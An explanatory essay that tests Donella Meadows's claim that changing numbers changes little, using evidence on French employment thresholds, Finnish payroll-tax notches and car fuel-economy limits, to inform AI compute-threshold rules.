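# How numeric thresholds reshape regulated industries, and what that predicts for AI rules

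## The claim that changing numbers changes little

A threshold rule changes legal duties or bans when a measured quantity crosses a stated number. Governments use such rules in most industries they regulate. Bank supervisors require a minimum ratio of a bank's own capital to its risk-weighted assets. The European Union fines carmakers whose new cars emit, on average, more than a set amount of CO2 per kilometre. The United States requires a licence to export chips above a set performance level to China. Since 2023 governments have begun to write threshold rules for artificial intelligence, and most of these are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

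Companies and officials can argue for years over where to set such a number. Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, thought most effort of this sort was misdirected. She was a pioneer of system dynamics, a method of modelling economies, ecosystems and organisations as stocks, flows and feedback loops. In her 1999 essay *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*, she ranked twelve ways of changing a system by how much they achieve, and put changing the numbers last.

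### Meadows's list

*A Tale of Two Conceptual Tools* (Laven, Mazé and Wallace, 2025) recounts that Meadows first drew up the list to explain what was wrong with the World Trade Organization and other trade deals. The list had nine entries in 1997 and twelve in 1999. She ranked them from 12, the easiest and weakest kind of change, to 1, the hardest and strongest.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Example |
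|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, or "parameters" | Taxes, subsidies, standards |
| 11 | The size of buffers | A shop's stock of goods |
| 10 | The physical layout of stocks and flows | A road network |
| 9 | The length of delays | The years it takes to build a power station |
| 8 | Feedback loops that correct errors | A thermostat |
| 7 | Feedback loops that amplify change | Interest that earns further interest |
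| 6 | Who has which information | An electricity meter in the hall, not the basement |
| 5 | Rules | Incentives, punishments, constraints |
| 4 | The power to alter the system's own structure | Biological evolution |
| 3 | Goals | A company's aim of growing |
| 2 | The outlook that goals and rules grow from | The belief that growth is good |
| 1 | The ability to step outside any outlook | Holding no outlook as the final truth |

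She put numbers last because of how system dynamics models the world. A stock is like water in a bathtub, and parameters are the settings of the taps and the drain. In her example, the national debt, spending adds to the stock and taxes reduce it, and politicians fight mostly over how much to tax and spend. She expected elections to change little because they replace the people who set those amounts but leave the system's structure, information, goals and rules the same.

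Her examples included the minimum wage, the land a country sets aside for conservation each year and the service charge on a bank account. She granted that people care about these numbers and that they matter to the people they directly affect, but she argued that they rarely change how the system behaves. Caps on campaign contributions had not cleaned up politics, and the Federal Reserve's adjustments to interest rates had not ended the business cycle. After decades of the strictest air-pollution standards in the world, Los Angeles had air that was less dirty but still not clean.

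The Los Angeles case is weaker support than it looks. Less dirty air is a change, possibly a large one, but Meadows counted it as a failure because the problem had not gone away. Few interventions of any rank would pass such a demanding test.

Meadows also attached a caveat to her ranking, which people who cite it often drop. A parameter gains leverage when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. Interest rates and birth rates can do this because they control how fast an amplifying feedback loop runs (place 7). A system's goal may itself be a number (place 3). Occasionally a system sits on a chaotic edge, where a tiny change in one number tips it from order into apparent disorder. Meadows thought such critical numbers much rarer than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay well away from those ranges. She thought most numbers sit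 in a grey area, and told the story of a friend who became a landlord and agonised over the exact fair rent until a financial adviser told him that a wide range of rents would give both him and the tenant a decent deal.

Meadows presented her ranking as a work in progress. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, points out that she backed it with argument, her own long experience and feedback from colleagues, and that nobody had formally validated it in 25 years and thousands of citations. He asks whether the order is even right. Later empirical work often assumes the ranking from the start. Dabard, Mann and Martín-López (2025), in *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations*, studied 129 local projects in two nature reserves, one in Germany and one in France. They used a version of Meadows's scale to sort the projects' effects into "shallow"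 and "deep", where "shallow" already meant limited impact. Such a study can show a lot about which conditions favour deep projects, but it cannot show that parameters are weak.

Laven and colleagues relay a different objection, which Chan and colleagues raised in 2020, that the framework fits badly where people have competing and changing purposes. Regulated industries fit that description. Unlike water in a bathtub, firms hire lawyers and redesign themselves when a number changes.

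### A number inside a rule

A more basic difficulty is that a regulatory threshold fits two places on the list. As a number it belongs at place 12, but it has force only as part of a rule, and Meadows put rules at place 5 and wrote that power over them is real power. Simplified versions of her list also separate numbers from rules. In 2017 Abson and colleagues reduced the twelve places to four levels, which run from parameters through feedbacks and design to intent, and rules fall under design. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review on the United Nations' development goals, treats these levels as nested, so that a system's goals shape its design and its design determines which parameters can be adjusted. On that view, a legislature that writes the first CO2 limit for cars changes the design, and one that later lowers the limit by five grams changes a parameter.

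"Changing numbers changes little" can mean two things. The strong claim is that an industry with a numeric threshold ends up much like the same industry without one. The weak claim is that changing the number in an existing rule does little. Meadows's remark about Los Angeles is closer to the strong claim, since it concerns the combined effect of decades of standards. Her tap-turning picture supports only the weak one. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, the weak claim could hold even if the first limit had remade its industry.

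People who apply the list do not always notice which kind of change they are looking at. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of how rural American veterans reach primary care, places the MISSION Act, a 2018 law that changed the distance requirements for using non-government doctors, among the minor changes that alter limits without transforming the system. It contrasts the law with a move to a single public payer. But the new rules also changed the quantity that officials measured, replacing a test of 40 miles from a government clinic with one of 30 minutes' average drive for primary care.

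A threshold rule has five parts: the metric, or the quantity it measures; the value at which duties change; who is counted; what follows from crossing the line; and who may change the rule. A speed limit has all five, and Montana has changed nearly all of them within living memory.

Under the Montana Legislature's *HB 312* (2025), the speed limit is 80 miles per hour on rural interstates, 65 on interstates within urban areas of 50,000 people or more, and 25 in urban districts, with other limits for other roads and for night driving. The Montana Code Annotated's *Special speed limitations on trucks, truck tractors, and motor-driven cycles* (2023) limits trucks rated above one ton to 70 on interstates and 65 elsewhere. The fine for speeding on an interstate is $40 for up to 10 miles per hour over the limit, $70 for 11 to 20, $120 for 21 to 30, and $200 beyond that. A daytime offence of no more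 than 10 over usually stays off the record that insurers use. The legislature sets the general limits, and a state commission or a local authority may change them for particular stretches of road.

The same value can have quite different effects depending on the other four pieces. In 1974, during the oil crisis, Congress and President Nixon imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour and threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not enforce it. Montana, which had no daytime limit of its own, complied but set the fine at $5 (Amestoy and Ragar 2023, *'I can't drive 55.' Why Montana's speed limits keep increasing*). Its drivers then had the same limit on paper as drivers in every other state, but risked only a $5 fine for breaking it.

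Isolating the effect of a number requires a case where nothing else changed, and such cases are scarce. Montana raised its interstate speed limit from 75 to 80 mph in 2015. Traffic deaths fell a couple of years later and began to rise again in 2020, but the state had raised speeding fines along with the limit, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The distinction between changing a number and changing other parts of a rule also arises in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating the value.

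### Rules, standards and Goodhart's law

A government can regulate without using a number. Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards, and most later work starts from the economic account in Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). The two differ in when the law gets its content. With a rule, lawmakers decide what conduct is lawful before anybody acts, and a court only has to find the facts, whereas with a standard, a court decides afterwards both what happened and whether it was acceptable. Kaplow's example was a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour compared with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. He treated how detailed a law is as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated.

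The choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on the cost of working out what the law requires, such as the right speed for a road. Under a rule, lawmakers do this once, in advance, which makes the rule more expensive to write. Under a standard, every driver, officer and judge does it again in each case. If a rule costs an extra *R* to draft and saves *s* each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper once people have applied it more than *R*/*s* times. That favours numbers for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, such as driving. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out what it requires at little cost. However, any single number will forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones.

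When Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, Montana went back to requiring that daytime drivers go no faster than was reasonable under the conditions. In March 1996 an officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 mph on a dry, almost empty road, and two juries convicted him. According to the Montana Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the state's attorney general could not tell the judges what speed would have been lawful there. About 190 officers were each using their own judgment, and the statute listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road without indicating how much each counted. The court held that the state could not punish people for speed alone without telling them the speed at which they broke the law. In 1999 the legislature set a limit of 75 mph on rural interstates.

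The 2025 text also keeps the standard, since drivers must still slow to a "reasonable and prudent" speed in bad conditions, and the number sets the maximum. Many threshold rules in other fields combine a number with a standard in this way.

Numbers have a particular weakness, known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, remarked at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a regularity in economic statistics is likely to fail once the authorities try to use it for control. He was talking about monetary targets. British economists had estimated a steady relation between interest rates and the quantity of money from 1960s data, and it broke down after a 1971 banking reform. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a policy that relies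 on the regularity changes those institutions.

Goodhart's law now covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure partly selects for luck. A measure that tracks the goal in the ordinary range may stop tracking it at the extremes. Changing a measure achieves nothing if it was only a symptom of what one cares about. People with other aims may also game the measure. Regulation is most exposed to gaming, because firms under a threshold rule know the metric exactly and have money at stake. They can shift effort from what the metric counts to something it does not count, which is called substitution.

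Goodhart's law does not support Meadows's claim, although some take firms' gaming of numbers as evidence that numbers are weak. A firm that redesigns its products to get round a limit has changed a great deal because of the limit, even if the regulator gains nothing. Meadows's claim concerns whether a number changes behaviour, which is a separate question from whether it achieves its purpose.

### What would count as evidence

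A useful test of the claim counts adjustment as little change and restructuring as more. Restructuring is a lasting change in what an industry makes, what it tries to invent, where it operates, or which firms remain. A carmaker adjusts if it trims the weight of an existing model to meet a CO2 limit, and restructures if it drops the model or permanently moves its engineers from diesel to batteries. A dip in sales that reverses within a year is not restructuring, and neither is extra paperwork, however expensive.

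The strong claim, that numeric rules do little, is stronger when an industry under a threshold rule looks the same on all four counts as a similar industry, or similar firms, outside it. It is also stronger when regulators set limits that firms would have met anyway, which is what Meadows's view of critical numbers predicts when the value is well within the grey area. The claim is weaker when covered firms become different from comparable uncovered ones and stay different.

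Testing the weak claim requires cases where the value changed but the metric, coverage, penalties and decision-makers did not. A slightly tighter limit that drew a correspondingly small response would support Meadows. A small change in the value that led to a lasting change of technology or location would count against her, but the caveat makes this hard to establish. Her defenders can say that any number that turned out to be powerful must have entered a critical range, and on those terms no case could refute her. Her estimate that such numbers are uncommon can still be tested.

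Even a fair count of cases will probably be biased against the claim that changing numbers changes little, because economists look for thresholds that had visible effects and seldom write papers about limits that changed nothing. Small and null results therefore deserve more weight than their number in the literature suggests. Governments also tend to introduce limits when something else is already pushing the industry the same way, which makes a limit's own effect hard to isolate. The 1974 speed limit, for example, arrived during an oil crisis that would have slowed some drivers anyway.

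## What firms do when a rule draws a line

In the 2000s, a French company that grew from 49 employees to 50 had to organise elections for a works council (a staff body with its own budget), set up a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing scheme. Economists call a threshold a notch when crossing it by a tiny amount causes a jump in cost or duty. A kink is a milder threshold, where each step beyond the line costs more than each step before it but the total does not jump, as when an extra euro of income falls into a higher tax band.

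Both kinds of line give people and firms a reason to bunch, or cluster in unusual numbers just on the favourable side. Economists developed their methods for studying bunching on taxes and later applied them to welfare programmes, education and regulation, according to Kleven's 2016 review, *Bunching*. The same logic applies to a firm's headcount, a car's weight or the compute used to train an AI model.

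### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs every firm with 50 or more employees the same 50,000 euros a year. Suppose also that each firm has an ideal size, the one it would choose without the rule, and that being *n* workers below it costs the firm 500 × *n*² euros a year. The formula uses a square because a firm gives up its least useful hire first, so each further worker it does without costs it more than the last.

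A firm with an ideal size above 49 workers has two sensible options. It can stay at 49 and remain smaller than ideal, or it can pay the 50,000 euros and grow to its ideal size. Stopping at 52 when the ideal is 55 makes no sense, because the firm would pay the same 50,000 euros and still have too few workers.

| Ideal size | Workers short at 49 | Yearly cost of staying at 49 | Choice if crossing costs €50,000 | Choice if crossing costs €100,000 |
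|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | €500 | Stay | Stay |
| 55 | 6 | €18,000 | Stay | Stay |
| 58 | 9 | €40,500 | Stay | Stay |
| 59 | 10 | €50,000 | Indifferent | Stay |
| 60 | 11 | €60,500 | Cross | Stay |
| 63 | 14 | €98,000 | Cross | Stay |
| 64 | 15 | €112,500 | Cross | Cross |

Every firm with an ideal size from 50 to 58 therefore stays at 49, so firms cluster at 49 and none have 50 to 58 workers. Firms with an ideal size of 60 or more pay the cost of complying and employ as many people as they would have without the rule. If the rule is new, a firm that already has 53 workers sheds four of them, while a firm growing towards 53 stops hiring at 49.

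When the cost of crossing the line doubles to 100,000 euros, the ideal sizes of the firms that stay at 49 employees range from 50 to 63 instead of 50 to 58. That is fourteen sizes instead of nine, but the number of missing jobs more than doubles. With 100 firms at each ideal size, it rises from 4,500 to 10,500, because the additional firms that stay at 49 are the furthest from their ideal size. Moving the line from 50 to 60 without changing the cost would shift the bunching to 59 and move the empty range above it up too, but if firms are spread evenly across sizes, the same number would bunch.

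### How economists measure bunching

Economists can't observe a firm's ideal size, so they infer it from the sizes firms choose. To use the bunching estimator, a researcher counts the firms at each size and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window around the line where the rule has distorted them. Extending the curve across the window gives an estimate of how many firms there would be at each size without the rule. The bunching is the surplus of actual firms over the curve just below the line, and the missing firms are the shortfall above it. The simplest version assumes that every missing firm has moved to just below the line, so the researcher can find the upper edge of the gap by raising it until the shortfall equals the surplus.

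Researchers can estimate a rule's cost from the width of the gap if they also know how much firms lose by staying small. In the example above, the firm at the edge is ten workers from 49, so the rule costs 500 × 10², or 50,000 euros. The histogram does not show the figure of 500, and a notch costing 5,000 euros would leave the same gap if being *n* workers short cost only 50 × *n*² euros. A wide gap can mean that the duties are expensive or that staying small is cheap, and researchers need outside evidence to tell which.

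The data have other limits. Firms cannot choose their size exactly, since staff resign and orders fall through, so real histograms show a hump over several sizes and then a dip, instead of a spike and then a gap. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, ran simulations with this sort of friction and concluded that the usual methods may underestimate how strongly people respond and overstate the precision of the estimate. Where several duties start at the same number, as at 50 employees in France, the histogram cannot show which of them firms are avoiding. It also cannot distinguish firms that stayed small from firms that only reported being small, or show whether the duties did any good.

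### France at 50 employees

The best-known estimate for France is by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. They used tax returns filed by French firms between 1995 and 2007, and their main results cover about 200,000 manufacturers. Far more of these had 49 employees than 50. The United States has no such drop at 50.

Their method differs from the standard estimator because they wanted to measure the effect on all firms, including those well above the threshold. In most countries, the number of firms of size *n* is roughly proportional to *n* to the power −β, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales. They combined this power law with an older economic model in which better managers run bigger firms, and added a cost that starts at 50 employees and has a fixed part and a part that rises with each worker. A fixed cost alone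 produces the pattern in the worked example, with a crowd of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, after which the line resumes at about its old height. A cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold hire somewhat less, so the line continues at a lower level.

The French line did continue at a lower level, and Garicano and colleagues used the size of the drop to estimate the cost per worker. If *T* is the height of the line above the threshold as a share of its height below, the cost is τ = *T*^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1)), where τ = 1.023 means the duties work like a 2.3% tax on wages. The remaining term, θ, describes how quickly extra workers become less useful to a firm. They set it at 0.8 based on earlier research and reported that the results held up under other plausible values, but the choice does affect the estimate. With β = 2 and a drop of 11%, the implied tax is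 about 2.4% if θ is 0.8 and about 6% if θ is 0.5, a value some economists have used in related work.

They estimated the 2.3% tax and an output loss of 3.4% of GDP. More than half of that loss comes from assuming that wages cannot fall freely. In their model, the duties make firms want fewer workers, and some workers become unemployed because France's minimum wage and collective agreements limit how far wages can fall. With fully flexible wages, pay would fall until everybody had a job again, and the loss would be 1.3% of GDP. Workers lose most, and small firms gain because they pay lower wages without having to take on the duties.

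Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the same line discourages invention. They matched the tax data to patent records for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the sample. The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, dips just below 50 and then rises more slowly. Firms just below the line might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rule, so the researchers also measured growth in foreign demand for the products each exporter already sold abroad, excluding imports from France. For example, a company that was selling cars to China in 2000 would have benefited from a Chinese boom it did nothing to cause.

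Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% increase in the size of a firm's market raised its patenting by about 1.1% two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees, just below the line, responded significantly less. The difference came entirely from ordinary patents. For the most cited tenth of patents, firms near the line responded about as much as others. Aghion and colleagues argue that a small improvement that would take a firm from 49 employees to 51 is not worth the added duties, but a breakthrough that would take it to 80 may be. Firms near the line were also more likely to respond to new demand with labour-saving patents, which let them produce more without hiring. This is induced innovation, in which a rule changes the direction of invention, and it is the French finding closest to restructuring.

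They also estimated that the rule lowers total innovation in France by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. This estimate is much less certain than the dip. It comes from comparing how steeply patenting rises with size among firms below 45 employees (a slope of 1.801) and among firms above 50 (1.709). The difference, 0.092, is smaller than the standard error on the first slope alone, 0.105, so the data are compatible with no difference. When they let the slopes vary within their margins of error, the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of about 1% to a loss of about 10%.

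### Declared size and actual size

Both studies rely mainly on the headcounts firms reported on their tax returns. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from social security records, which list every employee individually and determine their pensions. They used the same definition and dates as the tax form. In the recalculated data, the peak at 49 disappeared and the number of firms fell smoothly past 50.

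The two sources often differ by an employee or two, even for firms nowhere near the line, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of deliberate under-reporting. The pattern of mismatches reveals it. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% as actual size reached 50. Firms with 50 employees were the most likely to declare exactly one too few, firms with 51 were the most likely to declare exactly two too few, and so on past a gap of 20, which in each case puts the declared figure at 49. Random errors in the social security records could blur a real peak, but they would not produce this pattern. They would also have caused matching peaks in over-reporting, which Askenazy and colleagues did not find.

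French firms could easily under-report their headcount on tax returns. The figure did not affect their tax, so the tax authorities did not check it and a false number carried no real penalty. But public registers used the same figure, and unions and employees relied on it to judge whether they could demand a works council. The legal test instead used full-time equivalents over a period of months, which only the employer had the information to calculate. A works council could appoint an outside accountant to inspect the data, but workers still trying to get a council could not.

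In 2017, France's supreme civil court settled a profit-sharing dispute that depended on whether a company had employed 50.00 people in January 2005, as the works council's accountant calculated, or 49.67, as the employer's did.

In practice, the rule applied to whatever size the employer declared. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50 but did not jump at an actual size of 50 full-time equivalents. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not filed a works council election report. Firms declaring 49 employees were hiding their growth more than limiting it, since over the following year they added as many actual workers as firms declaring slightly more than 50.

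Aghion and colleagues reply that neither source is a perfect record of employment, and that unions and officials watch firms closely enough to deter cheating. They add that their national estimate compares firms well below the line with firms well above it, so false declarations at 49 should have little effect on it. Garicano and colleagues had already repeated their own analysis with the statistical office's social security figures and found similar results. But those full-time-equivalent figures leave out almost a quarter of jobs, which is one reason Askenazy and colleagues went back to the individual job records.

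Askenazy and colleagues make the stronger case about the peak, most of which consists of firms that were larger than they declared. The threshold still has a small real effect on size, since even the rebuilt headcounts change a little less from year to year just below 50 than just above.

The finding on patents is more reliable because patents come from a separate register, and a false headcount does not remove them. Larger firms normally patent more, so firms that under-report their headcount to appear below the line should raise the patenting rate just below it, but Aghion and colleagues found a dip there. However, the firms that under-report may be unusual in other ways.

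The estimate of 3.4% of GDP deserves little weight. It assumes that firms above the line complied with the duties, but many did not. It also treats the duties as a pure cost. Firms that declared 50 or more employees earned about 55,000 euros a year less profit than firms just below the line. Askenazy and colleagues traced about 40,000 euros of that to works councils and profit-sharing, and much of that money went to employees. Value added per worker was the same on both sides of the line.

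False declarations probably account for less of the response in some other countries. Pakistan doubled the turnover at which firms must register for value-added tax, from 5 million to 10 million rupees. *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) found that the revenue of firms that had been stuck at the old line then rose by about 38%. Some of that increase could be sales that firms had been hiding, but costs also rose by about 21%, which suggests that many firms were producing more.

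### Firms far above the line

Comparing firms on either side of a line can miss its effects on firms far above it. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) shows why with a model in which firms are either small or large. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each year 2% of the small ones become large and 8% of the large ones become small. The number of large firms settles at 200, with 16 firms moving each way every year. If a new rule deters a quarter of the small firms that would have grown, only 1.5% grow each year, and the number of large firms eventually falls to about 158. Large firms still shrink at the usual rate, but fewer small ones grow to replace them. Half of the fall takes about seven years.

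From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms whose annual capital depreciation was above 50,500 euros paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that line. Jysmä and colleagues used records of all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016 to compare firms before and after the higher rate was abolished. Using only data from before the abolition, they estimated that the higher rate had reduced the number of firms above the line by about 18%, and that the shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount. The distribution of firms after the abolition closely matched the one they had predicted. Researchers who study bunching can rarely check their estimated no-rule distribution against a real one.

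The notch also reduced employment, capital and value added by an average of about 10% in the firms it affected, including those that stayed below the line to avoid the higher rate. The conventional approach, which compares how firms above and below the line changed after the reform, found almost no effect. It treats the firms that stayed below the line on purpose as unaffected by the tax.

The Finnish results are the clearest evidence so far against the strong version of Meadows's claim, that an industry with a numeric threshold ends up much like the same industry without one. They concern the size firms reach. Jysmä and colleagues left out firms opening and closing, so the results do not show that the notch changed which firms survived. The effect also did not outlast the rule, since the missing larger firms appeared once the notch was gone.

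## Fuel-economy and CO2 limits: cars redesigned around the measurement

Limits on how much fuel cars burn usually apply to a carmaker's average, so a company can sell inefficient cars if it also sells enough efficient ones. The United States created the first large programme of this kind, Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE), in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. The required average for passenger cars rose from 18 miles per gallon for model year 1978 to 27.5 for 1985.

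The law uses a harmonic mean, which averages the fuel each car burns per mile:

fleet average = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …) / (*n*₁/*m*₁ + *n*₂/*m*₂ + …)

Here *n* is the number sold of each model and *m* is its miles per gallon in a laboratory test. Suppose a company sells 100,000 small cars that do 36 mpg and 100,000 large ones that do 21. The ordinary average is 28.5, which would meet a limit of 27.5. But if every car drives one mile, the small ones burn 2,778 gallons and the large ones 4,762. That is 7,540 gallons for 200,000 miles, or 26.5 mpg, so the company misses the limit by about one mile per gallon. It can close that gap in several ways.

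| What the company does | New figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the large car | 21 to 22.3 mpg | Average of 27.5 |
| Improves the small car | 36 to 39.8 mpg | Average of 27.5 |
| Changes its prices to sell more small cars | 113,500 small, 86,500 large | Average of 27.5 |
| Gets the large car classed as a light truck | No change to either car's mileage | Two separate averages, 36 and 21 |
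| Pays the fine | No change | Average of 26.5 |

Improving the large car by 1.3 mpg does as much as improving the small one by 3.8, because the large car burns more fuel. The fine grew with the shortfall, so it was a kink rather than a notch. For about two decades it was $5.50 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon, or $55 a car in this example. Several European luxury brands paid it year after year.

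### Cars that count as trucks

Congress allowed easier limits for light trucks, which in the 1970s were mostly working vehicles. From 1996 to 2004 a company's light trucks had to average 20.7 mpg and its cars 27.5. The large vehicle in the example, at 21 mpg, would pass if it were classified as a truck. The small car would then be 8.5 mpg above the minimum for cars. If the company let the small car's fuel economy fall to 27.5 mpg, both fleets would still comply, but the two vehicles together would burn 11% more fuel than the original pair, which broke the limit.

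The regulations defined a light truck by its features, such as ground clearance, four-wheel drive, or rear seats that fold or come out to leave a flat floor for cargo. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback launched in 2000, counted as a truck because of its removable seats. It used less fuel than Chrysler's pickups, so it raised the company's truck average. In 2004 Subaru altered the Outback, including the saloon version, to qualify as a truck.

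The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the fuel-economy limits, now blames its own categories for changing the market. In its 2025 proposal to loosen the limits, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, the agency argued that separate standards for cars and light trucks had led carmakers to nearly stop making station wagons in favour of minivans and crossovers (tall cars built on car platforms). By its count, 68% of new light vehicles met the definition of a light truck, but most of those could not realistically go off road and had little value for moving cargo. Carmakers had added some features only to satisfy the definition.

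This admission came from the agency that ran the rule, but it also supported the agency's case for a looser one, and it describes the market without estimating cause. Fuel prices were pushing the market in the same direction. Real petrol prices in the United States fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004 (Knittel, 2011, *Automobiles on Steroids*). Over the same years, light trucks went from about a fifth of new vehicles to about half.

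In the main study that separates the causes, *Attribute Production and Biased Technical Change in Automobiles*, Watten and Anderson found that the efficiency standards were "largely ineffective". They used data on American households from 1995 to 2017 to model both what buyers wanted and what it cost carmakers to provide it. Better technology improved size, acceleration and fuel economy together. Rising petrol prices pushed cars towards fuel economy, but a surge in demand for size and acceleration offset that effect.

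Europe never had an American-style truck category for family cars, yet SUVs now make up more than half of its new car sales too. This suggests that people bought bigger vehicles mainly because they preferred them. The comparison is imperfect, because European limits also favour heavy cars, though in a different way.

The two accounts fit together if taste decided how large American cars became and the regulatory category decided what kind of large car people bought. A family that wanted room for luggage in 1975 would have bought a wagon, which counted as a car. By 2005 carmakers had a reason to sell the same family a taller vehicle that counted as a light truck. The near-disappearance of the wagon counts as restructuring, but the rule doesn't explain all of the growth in SUVs.

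### Where the engineering went

The US fuel-economy limit for passenger cars dipped slightly for a few years after 1985, returned to 27.5 mpg in 1990 and stayed there until 2010. Car engineering kept improving, and Knittel measured by how much.

His method compares cars sold in the same year to find how much fuel economy a carmaker gives up for more weight, horsepower or torque. He then asks how the fuel economy of a car with the same weight and power changes from one year to the next, and treats that change as technical progress. In simplified form, the equation is

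ln(mpg) = *T* + *a* ln(weight) + *b* ln(horsepower) + *c* ln(torque)

where *T* is a separate number for each year, and *a*, *b* and *c* describe the trade-offs. If *T* rises by 0.1 between two years, a car with unchanged weight and power could go about 10% further on a gallon.

*Automobiles on Steroids* estimates that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% by 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. The average for new vehicles rose by less than 7% between 1980 and 2004. Over that period the average car gained 80% in horsepower and 12% in weight, and light trucks gained more on both. Carmakers had used most of the technical progress for improvements that did not raise measured fuel economy.

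This is a form of substitution, but the limit did not cause it in the way that France's 50-employee threshold caused false headcounts. Buyers wanted power, petrol was getting cheaper, and a fixed limit did not require carmakers to use each year's technical progress to save fuel. At most, the limit kept fuel economy from falling when petrol prices did, and it may not have done even that, since technical progress would have let cars gain power without losing mileage anyway.

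Petrol prices changed the fleet faster than the limits did. Knittel reports that the fuel economy of new cars rose by about 10% between 2004 and 2008, when petrol prices rose by more than 70% and the car limit did not change.

He also estimated that, to meet the standards Congress adopted in 2007, carmakers would have to do little more than stop adding weight and power. The tighter standards that the Obama administration announced soon afterwards would require some downsizing. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how far it is from where technology and tastes were already heading, and an unchanged limit can go from strict to irrelevant as they shift.

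### Heavier cars, easier limits

A flat limit favours companies that sell small cars. It also rewards any company for making its cars smaller and lighter. NHTSA says this happened in the early years of CAFE and left people in small cars more exposed in crashes. Many governments have since tied the limit to a car's size or weight, so that larger or heavier cars face an easier target. This gives carmakers a reason to make their cars larger or heavier.

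Japan's fuel-economy targets for 2010 fell in steps as cars got heavier. Petrol cars weighing 1,016 to 1,265 kilograms had to do 16 kilometres per litre, and those weighing 1,266 to 1,515 kilograms only 13. A 1,250-kilogram car that did 15 missed its target by 1, but if its maker added 16 kilograms, it would beat its new target by almost 2.

Each step is a notch that favours cars on its heavier side. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used the bunching at these steps to estimate how much weight the rule had added. About 10% of vehicles had bunched there, and carmakers had made those vehicles about 110 kilograms heavier on average.

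A histogram cannot show which cars moved, so Ito and Sallee also followed models from 2008 to 2012. In between, the government introduced a subsidy for cars that beat their fuel target. Heavier cars had easier targets, so a carmaker could qualify a model by making it more economical, heavier, or both. Ito and Sallee used the changes to estimate how much it cost carmakers to alter fuel economy and weight.

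Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which works against the aim of the rule, and do more harm to people outside it in a collision. Ito and Sallee estimate that the added weight costs other people about $1,500 per altered car, or $700 million a year across the Japanese market, which implies about 470,000 altered cars a year. The estimate depends on how dangerous weight is in crashes, which is harder to establish than the bunching.

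This is good evidence against the strong version of Meadows's claim. The weight steps had no engineering meaning, consumers had no reason to prefer a 1,270-kilogram car to a 1,260-kilogram one, and fuel prices and fashions do not change at round intervals of weight. Carmakers still redesigned a tenth of the market around the steps. Most of these redesigns adjusted existing models, though, and the evidence does not show that Japan's industry made a different kind of car.

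The European Union and the United States set limits that change gradually instead of in steps. The EU's first binding limit allowed a carmaker an extra 0.0457 grams of CO2 per kilometre for each kilogram its cars weighed above a reference weight. Adding 110 kilograms would have raised the limit by about 5 grams, and removing 110 kilograms would have lowered it by the same amount, which cancels part of the reward for making lighter cars. Because no point on the slope is better than its neighbours, carmakers have no reason to cluster at a particular weight, and any effect on weight is much harder to detect.

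Since model year 2011, US limits have depended on a vehicle's footprint, which is its wheelbase (the distance between the axles) multiplied by its track (the distance between the left and right wheels). A car with a wheelbase of 106 inches and a track of 61 inches has a footprint of about 45 square feet. Stretching the wheelbase by 4 inches adds 1.7 square feet and gives the car an easier target. Footprint is probably harder to manipulate than weight, because a carmaker can add weight with heavier equipment but usually has to redesign the underside of the car to change its footprint. NHTSA credits the footprint rule with "some positive effect" on the earlier shrinking of cars.

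Under an attribute rule, the published figure for the required fleet average is also only a forecast. As NHTSA explains, the US standards are curves that link footprint to fuel economy, and the average depends on what carmakers sell. If buyers switch to larger vehicles, the required average falls without any change in the law.

### Passing the test

In 2009 the EU replaced European carmakers' voluntary CO2 target with a legally binding one, a fleet average of 130 grams per kilometre by 2015. *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) treats this as an 18% cut. A company could comply by changing its prices to sell more of its economical cars, making its cars smaller, fitting better technology, or getting better test results from the same cars.

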